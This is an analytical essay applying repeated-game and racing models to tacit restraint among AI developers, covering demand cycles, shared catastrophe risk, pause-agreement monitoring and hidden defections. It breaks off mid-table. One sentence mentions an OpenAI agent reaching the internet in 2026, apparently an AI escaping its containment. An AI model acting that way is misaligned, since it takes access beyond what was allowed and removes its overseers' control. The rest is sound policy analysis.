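Suppose that developers A and B play the prisoner's dilemma from before, where each gets 3 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Now a lull halves every payoff, and a surge, when there is much more to win, doubles it. Each period has a 2/3 chance of being a lull and a 1/3 chance of being a surge, regardless of earlier periods, and both developers know which it is before they choose. The average multiplier is 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 2 = 1, so the average stakes are unchanged.

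With the original payoffs, a defector gained 2 at once and lost 2 in every later period. It now gains 1 by defecting in a lull and 4 by defecting in a surge. Each later period of racing costs it 1 if that period is a lull and 4 if it is a surge, which averages 2. If both developers would otherwise hold back in every period, all those later losses are worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today. Restraint in a surge therefore requires

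2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 4, and hence δ ≥ 2/3.

Restraint in a lull is then easy, because the same loss has to outweigh a gain of only 1.

If δ is below 2/3, restraint fails in surges. Both developers then expect to race in every surge, whatever either of them does now. A developer that defects in a lull can lose only the joint restraint of later lulls, which is worth 1 in two periods out of three. Restraint in a lull now requires

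(2/3) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, and hence δ ≥ 0.6.

The table shows three cases.

| Discount factor | Later loss if restraint would hold in lulls and surges | Later loss if it would hold only in lulls | Where restraint is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 2.4 | 0.8 | Nowhere |
| 0.65 | 3.7 | 1.2 | In lulls only |
| 0.75 | 6 | 2 | In lulls and surges |

The first row shows how surges can undermine restraint in lulls. A later loss of 2.4 would easily deter a developer from defecting in a lull to gain 1, but not from defecting in a surge to gain 4. Since restraint then fails in surges, a developer that defects in a lull loses only the later benefits of restraint in lulls. That loss is 0.8, which is less than the gain of 1, so restraint fails in lulls too. With steady payoffs, a discount factor of 0.55 would have been enough to sustain restraint, because the threshold was 0.5.

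Restraint would be no easier to sustain in a permanent lull than in an ordinary market. Halving every payoff forever halves both the gain from defecting and the loss from punishment, so the threshold returns to 0.5. Low stakes today make restraint easier only if the stakes will rise later and the developers expect to keep some restraint when they do.

Rotemberg and Saloner model firms that can collude partially. In a boom, these firms lower their price just enough to remove the temptation to undercut it, so restraint weakens without collapsing. They also consider firms that can only collude fully or compete fully, as in the example here. These firms know that the high price cannot survive a strong boom, so each competes because it expects the others to. AI developers may be closer to this all-or-nothing case, if Schelling was right that rivals who cannot negotiate have trouble settling on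 matters of degree.

People do not always follow this arithmetic. Kloosterman (2019), in *Cooperation in stochastic games*, ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs changed at random. With enough experience, players cooperated more in the versions where the likely future favoured it, but they also kept cooperating after the payoffs had changed so that cooperation was no longer an equilibrium. A surge may therefore break restraint later than the theory predicts, at least among people who have already been cooperating.

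### When everyone can see the change coming

In most industries, one month of high demand tends to follow another, and firms can often foresee a downturn. Haltiwanger and Harrington's *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior* (1991) replaced random changes in demand with a cycle that firms can predict. In the model, the gain from undercutting is still greatest in a boom, but firms find it hardest to collude in a recession, because a price war would then destroy relatively little future profit. At the same level of demand, firms charge less when demand is falling than when it is rising.

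The payoffs above can show why. Suppose the multiplier cycles through 0.5, 1, 2 and 1, and the discount factor is 0.75.

| Stage | Multiplier | Gain from defecting now | Later losses, valued today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lull | 0.5 | 1 | 7.2 |
| Rising | 1 | 2 | 7.6 |
| Surge | 2 | 4 | 6.1 |
| Falling | 1 | 2 | 6.1 |

A developer gains as much by defecting when the stakes are rising as when they are falling. But it loses more by defecting when they are rising, because the surge comes next. Restraint is worth most to the developer during the surge, and it discounts that loss least because the loss comes soonest. Restraint is hardest to sustain during the surge, when the gain from defecting is largest and a decline comes next.

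*Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle* (Fabra, 2003) points out that in Rotemberg and Saloner's model, firms also expect demand to fall during a boom, since the next period will on average be worse. Fabra uses "boom" only for periods after which demand keeps rising, so the peak already belongs to the recession. In both theories, then, restraint is at risk when current gains are large compared with expected future gains.

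*Collusion over the Business Cycle* (1997) presents a later model in which phases of fast and slow growth alternate at random. In good times, the highest prices that firms can sustain may rise if fast growth tends to persist and fall if it tends to reverse. The paper interprets Rotemberg and Saloner's result as describing brief shocks within these longer phases.

Most AI developers expect AI to become more valuable, so a quiet period should resemble the lull in the table, where defecting brings a gain of 1 and a loss of 7.2, provided they expect restraint to last through the coming surge. That loss includes the benefits of joint restraint during the surge, so developers who expect restraint to collapse by then have less to lose by defecting now. Rotemberg and Saloner suggest that this happened in an American railway cartel of the 1880s, whose members had reason to cut prices at once when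 they foresaw a price war.

### What petrol margins show

*Dynamic Pricing in Retail Gasoline Markets* (Borenstein and Shepard, 1996) tests whether firms look ahead in this way, using petrol sales and prices from 43 American cities over 72 months. Borenstein and Shepard examined whether the margin, the retail price minus the cost of the petrol, depended on what sellers could expect in the following month.

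For any given level of current demand and cost, margins were higher when demand was about to rise and lower when costs were about to rise. This fits tacit collusion because sellers who expect good profits next month have more to lose from a price war. In a working paper using data from 59 cities, Borenstein and Shepard (1993) estimated that the current margin was about 3.7 per cent higher when the next month's demand was 10 per cent higher, and lower by the same amount when the next month's wholesale price was 10 per cent higher.

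Stations might also change their prices because of how much petrol they have stored, or to keep loyal customers for the next month. Borenstein and Shepard found that neither explanation fitted the data.

The study is better evidence for the effect of expectations than for the breakdown of restraint. It shows margins widening and narrowing from month to month, but a seller with a thinner margin may still be showing restraint. Petrol sellers also post their prices on large signs and can match a rival's cut within a day. AI developers cannot see one another's training runs as easily, and they have far less practice at interpreting each other's behaviour.

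### Whether the argument carries over to AI

The slow periods economists describe offer little to win, whereas a lull among AI developers may still offer a great deal. The lull before ChatGPT was closer to the economists' case, because hardly anyone knew how much a public chatbot would be worth, and a developer that held one back did not think it was giving up much. ChatGPT's success made the stakes seem higher.

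The stakes were already high in August 2026, so if lulls are safe because stakes are low, this one had little protection. The companies had slowed down because of accidents and security worries, while customers and investors wanted more from them than ever. A developer racing alone that month might have made the kind of gain that the example assigns to a surge.

Research also differs from a price cut in how long it pays. A price cut earns extra profit only until rivals match it. What a developer learns from secret research in a lull is still useful after rivals have discovered the research and started racing. Suppose that a developer that defects in a lull enters the next surge with a better model and earns 10 there, the payoff of racing alone, instead of the 2 it would earn from joint racing. It gains 8 extra when the first surge arrives. With a 1/3 chance of a surge in each period, that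 prospect is worth

8 × (δ/3)/(1 − 2δ/3)

today. With a discount factor of 0.75 this comes to 4, so the total gain from defecting in a lull rises from 1 to 5, compared with a later loss of 6. With a discount factor of 2/3, which was just enough for restraint in both states, the gain is 4.2 and the loss is 4, so restraint now fails even in the lull. The lead is worth less if rivals can copy the work before the surge comes. But the low temptation of a lull depends on the gain ending when the lull does, and for research it may not.

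The next surge might also decide the contest. In the original example lulls return after each surge, and developers can punish one another in them. Suppose instead that the first surge settles who wins, so that nothing a developer did before can affect its payoffs afterwards. A developer that defects in a lull can then be made to pay only if the lull continues, which has a 2/3 chance in each period. Restraint requires

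(2/3)δ ≥ 0.5, and hence δ ≥ 0.75,

compared with 0.6 when lulls return. If the chance of a decisive surge in each period were 1/2, no discount factor below 1 would be high enough. This calculation ignores any head start from secret research, which would make restraint harder still.

Developers disagree about whether any surge will be decisive, but the belief that one will be can break restraint even if it is false. In laboratory experiments, people keep cooperating for longer than the theory predicts when the end of a game is near. Bigoni, Casari and colleagues ran prisoner's dilemma experiments in which players could change their choices almost continuously. Cooperation was easier to sustain when players knew exactly when the game would end than when it ended at random. Some players defected near the end, but they did so later as they gained experience. These players could respond to a defection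 almost at once, but a developer may not learn of a rival's secret training run for months.

Spare computing power might make restraint easier to sustain in a lull. Fabra studies firms that cannot produce more than a fixed amount. In a boom such firms are selling nearly all they can make, so they cannot punish a defector by flooding the market. In a recession they have spare capacity and can punish severely. When capacity is tight enough, firms find it hardest to collude while demand is rising, the reverse of Haltiwanger and Harrington's result. By analogy, developers that have slowed their training in a lull have computing power they could quickly use to punish a defector, while in a surge they may have none to spare. Nobody seems to have tested this for AI, and the same spare computing power would help a developer to defect.

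A quiet lull may also make racing seem less dangerous. This is an inference, since the pricing models contain no shared danger. In the stag hunt described earlier, perceived danger cut the value of racing alone from 5 to 2. If several months without an incident led a developer to halve that reduction, racing alone would be worth 3.5 to it, and the stag hunt would turn back into a prisoner's dilemma. The developer might be right, if safety work had made its models safer in the meantime. It might also be wrong, if there were fewer accidents only because the lull had reduced the number of risky training runs. The events of 2026 do not test this, since an OpenAI agent reached the internet only weeks after the August lull ended.

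### How a long pause shortens the time to respond

In the analysis so far, the lull itself leaves developers' abilities unchanged. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause that changes them. Two states, such as the United States and China, agree to stop improving their most capable AI while they continue safety research. One is six months ahead of the other, and both keep acquiring chips and building data centres.

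Gan measures how long the follower would need to catch up with the leader if it secretly resumed research while the leader stayed paused. At the start of the pause, this catch-up time is 12 months. It is twice the six-month lead because the follower makes most of its early progress by learning from the leader's work, and there is less left to learn as it gets closer. Total computing power doubles every six months, and in the model it takes four times as much to do research twice as fast. Research capacity therefore doubles every year, even though neither state is using it to advance, so a follower that cheats late in the pause starts from the same point as an early one but moves faster.

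To deter this, the states pay for monitoring. Gan gives each state 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it gets away with a secret advance, and 1 if both race, which is also what happens if it is caught in time. A state that cheats with a chance q of being caught can expect 3.2 − 2.2q. Complying is at least as good if

2.5 ≥ 3.2 − 2.2q, and hence q ≥ 0.32.

Monitoring must therefore have about a 32 per cent chance of exposing a secret advance before the follower catches up. The sooner the follower would catch up, the more intensive the monitoring has to be. But each state's payoff from complying is only 1.5 higher than its payoff from racing, so it will reject inspections that would reduce its payoff by more than that.

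| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time in months | Each state's payoff after paying for monitoring (racing gives 1) | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 | No |

Cooperation can be sustained until month 18.9, when catch-up time falls to 6.89 months and the necessary monitoring uses up the whole gain from cooperating. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last until month 31.8. If it cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin. Even before month 18.9, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed, because joint racing is an equilibrium throughout.

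Gan chose these numbers to show how the parts of the model fit together, and had no evidence for what the states would gain or what monitoring would cost. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat. But in Gan's calibration, a leader that waited out a 36-month pause while the follower cheated would still reach the final stage of AI development first after restarting. The deadline therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

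Gan's model concerns states that have signed an agreement and pay for inspections. Developers that practise tacit restraint have no agreement or inspections, so they cannot buy the extra monitoring that sustains the agreement in the model for a while. If Amodei is right about how short their leads are, they are also closer together than Gan's two states. Gan finds that a follower six months behind the leader, but with as much computing power, would catch up in 4.4 months from the start. At the original cost of monitoring, that leader and follower could not begin an agreement.

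This effect matters more the longer the lull lasts. If research capacity doubles every year, as Gan assumes, it grows by about 8 per cent during a six-week lull like that of 2026 and quadruples during a two-year lull.

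## When shared danger makes restraint self-enforcing

In the repeated games described above, a developer holds back because its rivals would retaliate if it didn't. But a developer that thinks its next model may cause a disaster has a reason to wait even if no rival would retaliate. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh calculate how great the danger must be for two profit-seeking firms to slow frontier development without an agreement.

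### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. Safety work, which neither firm controls, sets a threshold that rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. If the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the threshold, both firms face a hazard, the chance per unit of time that a disaster will permanently end their profits. The hazard never decreases as that firm moves further above the threshold.

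The danger depends only on the more advanced firm, so a follower can race without adding to it. A firm that pauses above the threshold remains dangerous until safety work catches up with what it has already built.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. They assume that development costs nothing and that α is greater than β, so if both firms race, both profits grow at rate α − β.

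Suppose that the firms start level, exactly at the threshold, and that the hazard is a constant λ anywhere above it. Let r be the rate at which they discount future profits, so a higher r means less patience. If both pace forever, profits grow at g(α − β) without danger, and each unit of current profit is worth

1/(r − g(α − β)).

If both race forever, profits grow at α − β, but the hazard reduces their expected value just as extra impatience would. Each unit of current profit is then worth

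1/(r + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth that both firms give up by pacing. If the hazard is lower than this, permanent pacing fails, because either firm can race and get at least the value of joint racing, whatever its rival does.

A second cutoff determines whether the firms might race anyway. Suppose a firm is slightly ahead, exactly at the threshold, and its rival will race no matter what. If the leader slows to speed g, it avoids the hazard while it stays ahead, but it gives up growth at the full rate of (1 − g)α because its rival does not slow down. The leader will therefore slow down by itself only if λ is greater than (1 − g)α. Above this cutoff, racing in every position is no longer an equilibrium.

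Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. The danger is great enough that each firm would rather pace together than race together, but too small to make a firm slow down alone.

If the hazard increases as the leader moves further above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give racing the same value. In one of their examples, where α is 2, β is 1, g is 1/2 and r is 3, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The time unit is arbitrary, so only the comparisons matter.

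| Effective hazard | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | Which strategy is an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | Pacing |

At a discount rate of 0.3, the firms cannot hold back forever, but they might still do so for a while. Fudenberg and Koh can rule out all restraint only for less patient firms, those with a discount rate above 4.7 in this example.

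In the pacing equilibrium, the firms respond only to their current positions, not to past defections. They pace when they are level at the threshold, and a firm that falls behind races to catch up. A firm that breaks away gains almost no lead, because its rival sees the move and immediately races too. Fudenberg and Koh show that a threat to race forever after any defection can also sustain pacing, and that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain.

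Restraint that suits both firms is not always safe. If a lone advance is profitable enough relative to the hazard and the discount rate, both firms can do better by taking turns racing above the threshold than by pacing.

### Why a leader might let its rival catch up

A leader that slows down gives up part of its lead, and it benefits only if the follower also slows down after catching up. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which the effective hazard is 0.9 and the leader, exactly at the threshold, is 0.1 ahead. If the follower will keep racing after it catches up, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader per unit of its current profit and racing at once is worth 0.3448, so the leader races. If the follower will slow down instead, the value of slowing down rises to 0.370, so the leader should wait.

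The table extends this calculation to longer leads, assuming a constant hazard of 0.9.

| Lead | Racing | Slowing, if the follower then paces | Slowing, if the follower keeps racing | Lowest chance of the follower pacing at which the leader should slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.345 | 0.370 | 0.340 | 17% |
| 0.2 | 0.345 | 0.353 | 0.337 | 48% |
| 0.3 | 0.345 | 0.344 | 0.335 | none is high enough |

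With a lead of 0.1, the leader earns about 35 per cent more than the follower. With a lead of 0.3, it earns about two and a half times as much and would rather race than share the market, even if it were certain that the follower would pace. Restraint is therefore easier when the developers are close together.

Restraint is also easier when safety work is not far behind. Two equally capable firms above the threshold would have to pause until safety caught up, and they would be in danger the whole time. At a constant hazard of 0.9, they do better to pause only if the wait is shorter than about 0.12 units of time, roughly a ninth of the average time until a disaster. Otherwise, they do better to keep racing despite the danger. Shared danger may therefore fail to sustain a lull that begins after capabilities have moved far ahead of safety.

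Anthropic postponed pretraining while OpenAI and Google continued, which resembles a leader letting its rivals catch up. But it fits this account only if Anthropic was ahead and thought its rivals might slow down once they caught up, and Amodei gave neither as a reason.

### How faster safety work and patience help

When safety work is faster, pacing firms give up less growth. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.7, with α and β as before.

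| Speed of safety work (g) | Cutoffs | Which strategy is an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 and 1.6 | Racing |
| 0.5 | 0.5 and 1.0 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.8 | 0.2 and 0.4 | Pacing |

If the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, faster safety work also makes racing less dangerous by keeping the firms closer to the threshold, which weakens their incentive for restraint. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the loss of racing's growth advantage matters at least as much, as long as each further step above the threshold adds no more danger than the last. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance, even safety work that is almost as fast as racing does not always eliminate the racing equilibrium.

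Real developers can influence the speed of safety work, which the model takes as given. Anthropic's decision to move staff to alignment and security may therefore make restraint more attractive to its rivals too, if it shares what those staff learn.

Patience favours pacing because a race becomes more dangerous as it goes on, and a patient firm gives more weight to the later danger. If the hazard is constant, patience does not affect the cutoffs. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, patience instead supports cooperation by making a firm care more about future retaliation.

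The stock market may make developers less patient. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a Council on Foreign Relations interview published in September 2026, Martin says that investors' reactions give companies a strong incentive not to slow down, even if their leaders sincerely believe they should.

### When a stop is final

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that race at full speed until each decides to stop. A firm that stops cannot restart, and its rival sees immediately that it has stopped. The hazard depends on how advanced the leading firm is, and it disappears once both firms have stopped. It is as if disaster would strike at some unknown level of technology, and the firms could avoid it only by stopping before they reached that level.

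Suppose again that α is 2 and β is 1, and that the hazard rises as the technology advances. If A has already stopped, B keeps racing as long as racing raises its profit faster than it adds danger. B therefore stops when the hazard reaches 2.

Now suppose both firms are still racing at that point. If A stops, B will see this and stop too, so A can end the danger by itself. If A continues, it takes on more danger than the advance is worth, even if B stands still. A therefore stops, and B can reason the same way, so neither firm goes further.

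Both firms would have been better off stopping when the hazard was 1, because beyond that point the growth from racing together, α − β, no longer makes up for the danger. But neither firm is willing to stop there first, because its rival would continue to 2 and the firm that stopped could not respond. When firms can restart, they can sustain restraint at lower levels of danger, because a rival that breaks away gains no lasting lead. But being able to restart also makes it possible for them to race forever in the middle region.

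With these payoffs, competing firms stop at the same point as a monopolist would. In general, they stop at that point or later. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival's progress never reduces, and may increase, the percentage by which a firm can raise its own profit by advancing. The last firm still racing therefore has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist would.

A race that is certain to end can still be very dangerous. In one of their examples, two firms share a prize that grows with their technology, and the more advanced firm gets the larger share. With one set of values from their charts, a monopolist stops after 1.9 units of time, and competing firms stop by 3.5 at the latest. The chance of a disaster by then is 44 per cent for the monopolist and 78 per cent for firms that continue until 3.5, as both do in one equilibrium.

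These results hold only if each firm sees immediately when its rival stops and trusts that the rival is rational. If either condition fails, the race may continue past this point.

### Which equilibrium developers would play

Fudenberg and Koh recount that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Amodei said he would prefer that as well. These answers fit the middle region, where each firm wants to pace if its rival does. But they are weak evidence of what either company would do, because they didn't commit either one to anything.

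Firms in the middle region could reach more than one equilibrium, and game theory does not determine which one they will reach. In the experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette reviewed, about half the players defected even when cooperation could be an equilibrium, but cooperation was more common when players needed less confidence in each other for it to be worthwhile.

Two of the games in the review had the same 87.5 per cent chance of another round. In one, cooperating was worthwhile if a player thought there was at least a 5 per cent chance of meeting a grim-trigger player, and 86 per cent of people cooperated at the start of the seventh repeated game. In the other, a player who cooperated alone lost much more, so the required chance was 35 per cent, and no more than 35 per cent of people cooperated.

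Dal Bó and Fréchette also asked people to write down complete strategies. The table compares the share who chose to defect in every round with the required confidence, calculated from their formula.

| Chance of another round | Temptation to defect | Lowest chance of meeting a grim-trigger player at which cooperating pays | Share who always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Strong | 10% | 22% |
| 75% | Weak | 16% | 12% |
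| 90% | Strong | 22% | 14% |
| 50% | Weak | 39% | 25% |
| 75% | Strong | 81% | 47% |
| 50% | Strong | none is high enough | 53% |

The more confidence cooperation requires, the more people defect every time, except in the top row, which comes from a small group. Even when cooperation requires little confidence, at least one in ten people defects every time.

The leader that was 0.1 ahead needed a 17 per cent chance that its follower would pace. Judging by these experiments, most experienced players would take that chance. At a lead of 0.2, the leader needed a 48 per cent chance, which many of them would not take. The comparison is loose because the experiments contained no disaster and the players could practise.

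Players were also about 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with their next partner if their previous partner had begun by cooperating. Dal Bó and Fréchette suggest that when people start out close to the required level of confidence, chance experiences can lead to very different behaviour in the long run. Developers in the middle region may be equally sensitive to how the first slowdown turns out. If a company slows down and its rivals race past it, other companies will probably be less willing to try.

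In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested people on a task closer to AI development. In each round, paired players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback if that player won or tied the race. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

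Players chose unsafe development about equally often when the maximum risk was 60 per cent and when it was 90 per cent. They chose it more often after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when behind than when ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these last comparisons in advance, so the results are tentative. They resemble the pacing equilibrium, in which a follower races and a leader may slow down, but they cast doubt on the idea that more danger by itself brings more restraint. However, the experiment did not test shared danger, because a player could not suffer a disaster that the opponent had caused.

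### When developers disagree about the danger

In both models, the firms know the hazard and agree on it. Suppose instead that A thinks the hazard is 0.9 and B thinks it is 0.3. In the first table, B values racing at 0.435 and pacing at 0.400, so B races. A cannot reduce the danger by slowing down, because B is now the more advanced firm and determines the hazard. A would only lose profit, so it races too, although it believes both firms are making a mistake. Tacit restraint may therefore depend on the least worried of the leading developers.

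In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a study of whether states would halt work on superintelligence out of self-interest, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also stress that players act on the danger they perceive. They argue that this perception is growing, citing public statements and opinion polls. One example is a 2023 statement, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But all three companies kept advancing the frontier for years afterwards. The statement doesn't show whether their leaders thought the danger too small to justify slowing down, or were in the middle region and expected one another to race.

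The models also assume that a disaster hits both firms equally, but the accidents of 2026 did not. OpenAI paused training after its September accident, while Anthropic went on releasing models. Expecting to suffer from its own accidents gives a developer a reason to be careful unilaterally, but no reason to want its rivals to slow down. It may even gain when they have an accident. Accidents would become a shared danger if, for example, governments responded to one company's disaster by shutting down the whole industry.

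Another doubtful assumption is that a follower adds no danger. If a less advanced firm has poor security or trains its models less carefully, it may cause a disaster before it catches up. The leader then cannot make itself safe by waiting, so it has less reason to give up its lead.

Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose once whether to race or pause. They find that a race is most dangerous when the states are nearly level, because cutting corners on safety can then decide who wins. In the calculation above, by contrast, a leader finds it easiest to slow down when its lead is short. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see each other's progress and respond. If AI developers can't do this, close competition may make restraint harder.

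Roussel and colleagues also describe a case in which the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Both models have only two players, but Fudenberg and Koh argue that the stopping point in *Racing to Ruin* also holds with more than two firms, as long as each sees the others stop immediately.

### Overstated danger and self-serving restraint

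Critics of restraint can accept that AI is dangerous and still argue that the risk is too small to make restraint profitable. Suppose joint racing would raise each company's profits by 20 per cent a year, and safety work advances at half the speed of racing. Pacing would give up half of that growth, so a company that cares only about profit should hold back only if the risk of catastrophe from racing is about 10 per cent a year or more. Few people who worry about AI think it is that high. Roussel and colleagues use a total risk of 15 per cent, based on surveys of researchers. Spread evenly over ten years, that is about 1.6 per cent a year. Permanent pacing could then last only if joint racing raised profits by no more than about 3 per cent a year.

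Investors expect far more growth than that. Martin reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars. Given these figures, the critics are right that shared danger will probably not restrain companies that pursue only profit.

Racing may still be bad for everyone else, who would bear much of the harm. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the harm from a catastrophe can exceed everything a state could gain by winning. A hazard of 1.6 per cent a year might be too low to stop a company but far higher than the public would accept. Critics can reply that delay also harms the public, for example by postponing medical advances. Whether racing is worse for the public than delay depends on the size of these losses, which Fudenberg and Koh don't try to measure in either of their models.

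The hazard that matters to a company may also be higher than the surveys suggest, because a company could lose its profits if an accident far smaller than a global catastrophe led governments to ban its products.

Other critics think restraint mainly serves the companies that practise it. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could protect established firms from competition. The suspicion has some basis in theory. If β were greater than α, each firm would lose more from its rival's progress than it gained from its own, so joint racing would reduce both firms' profits. Both would then benefit from slowing down even if AI posed no danger, and their restraint would be ordinary collusion that looked like caution from outside.

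Martin notes that AI stocks fell after leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026. This is some evidence against the view that the slowdown would work like a cartel, since investors who expected that should have welcomed it. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was listed at the time, and a slowdown could help AI developers while hurting the companies that sell them chips and data centres.

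Some critics object that restraint rewards whoever ignores it. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which argued that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". This objection applies less to tacit restraint, because developers stop holding back when they see a rival advance. Tacit restraint also doesn't keep newcomers out, since a company that is not holding back can use the lull to catch up. The objection that restraint protects established firms therefore applies more to a law that also binds newcomers.

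## Reporting and what rivals can see

Tacit restraint can last only if developers find out when a rival abandons it. In the grim-trigger calculation, they find out after one period and never wrongly suspect a rival that is still showing restraint. Neither assumption suits AI well, because developers do much of their work on models that nobody outside the company can use.

### How long a defection stays hidden

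The detection lag is the time between a defection and its discovery by rivals. Suppose that A defects and B discovers this after k periods. With the payoffs of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, A earns 5 in each of those k periods and 1 in every later period, when both race. A does at least as well by holding back if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) + δᵏ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δᵏ, so δᵏ ≥ 0.5. This means a payoff that arrives when the lag ends must be worth at least half as much as the same payoff today.

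| Periods before discovery | Lowest discount factor that sustains restraint |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.94 |
| 24 | 0.97 |

If a period is a month, a company that borrows at ordinary interest rates should easily reach a discount factor of 0.94. But a developer that sees a 10 per cent chance each month of someone winning outright has a discount factor of at most 0.9, so it will hold back only if it expects rivals to discover a breach within six months.

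If rivals have a chance q of discovering a defection in each period, the condition becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + q). With a one-in-four chance, the average lag is four periods and the threshold is 0.8, compared with 0.84 for a fixed four-period lag. Unpredictable discovery deters slightly better because rivals may catch the defector in the first period.

### When rivals see only released models

In the basic model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms that share a danger see each other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also analyze a version in which new capability stays internal for a fixed time L before a firm deploys it. Before deployment, the capability earns nothing, adds no danger and is invisible to the rival.

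Suppose a firm secretly switches from pacing to racing. Its released models begin to improve faster after a time L, and its rival then starts racing too. But the rival's faster work takes another L to reach the market. During that second interval, only the defector sells models that improve at full speed. It builds a lead of (1 − g)L, where g is the speed of safety work, and keeps that lead because both firms race from then on.

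The value of this defection can be compared with the value of pacing, using the same example as before (α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and r = 3, with a constant hazard λ above the safety threshold). Per unit of profit at the moment when the faster models first appear, defecting is worth

B(L) = (1 − x)/(1.5 + λ) + x/(2 + λ), where x = e^(−(1.5 + λ)L).

The first term covers the time before the rival's response reaches the market, when the defector's profit grows at 1.5. The second covers the race that follows, when it grows at only 1. Pacing forever is worth P(0) = 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4. The longest lag that sustains pacing is the one at which B(L) equals P(0). For a hazard of 0.8,

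(1 − x)/2.3 + x/2.8 = 0.4,

so x = 0.448 and L = −ln(0.448)/2.3, or about 0.35.

| Hazard | Longest lag that sustains pacing | That lag as a share of the average time until a disaster in a race | How much more than its rival a defector would earn after that lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 5% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 28% | 69% |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 55% | 149% |

The more dangerous racing is, the longer the lag that restraint can survive. Below a hazard of 0.5, restraint cannot last at any lag, however short. At 1 or above, it can last at any lag, because a firm would not gain from racing even if its rival never responded. Both firms racing also remains an equilibrium at every lag, since a firm cannot reduce the danger by slowing down alone while an equally advanced rival races.

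Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance through an outside evaluator who works inside the company. This would shorten the lag before rivals learn of that progress, even if the firms released their models no sooner.

In practice, the public may not learn of a model until months after its training ends. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, made them public on 5 November, by code name only, about four months after the first had finished training.

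Someone who watched only released models would also have misjudged Anthropic's speed. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they could have argued the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. Including the internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9 times the earlier rate.

In the model the lag is fixed, but a real developer chooses when to deploy and may delay a release as a form of restraint. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's pause in the general release of new frontier models may have made the public safer, but they also left rivals with less evidence of what each company had built. A pause in releases can therefore make a pause in development harder to sustain, unless the developer reports its internal progress another way.

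### False alarms

Rivals may also see a defection where there is none. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that limit their output to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce, so when the price drops, it cannot tell whether a rival cheated or customers wanted less. The firms therefore follow a rule that if the price falls below a certain level, they all abandon restraint for a fixed number of periods and then return to it.

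In equilibrium nobody cheats, so every price war begins with a fall in demand. The firms can work this out, but they still have to go through with the price war, because if they assumed nobody had cheated and ignored low prices, a firm could soon cheat without penalty, and would.

A similar calculation shows how much noise restraint among AI developers could survive. Suppose that A and B cannot see each other's choices, but both see any alarm, such as a surprising benchmark score. In each period the alarm goes off with probability d if one of them has defected and f if neither has. After an alarm, both race forever. While restraint lasts, its value to each developer exceeds that of joint racing by

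W = 2/(1 − δ + δf).

A developer that defects gains 2 at once but raises the chance of an alarm by d − f. Restraint therefore requires δ(d − f)W ≥ 2, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1/(1 + d − 2f).

| Chance of an alarm after a defection | Chance of a false alarm | Lowest discount factor that sustains restraint | Average number of periods before a false alarm |
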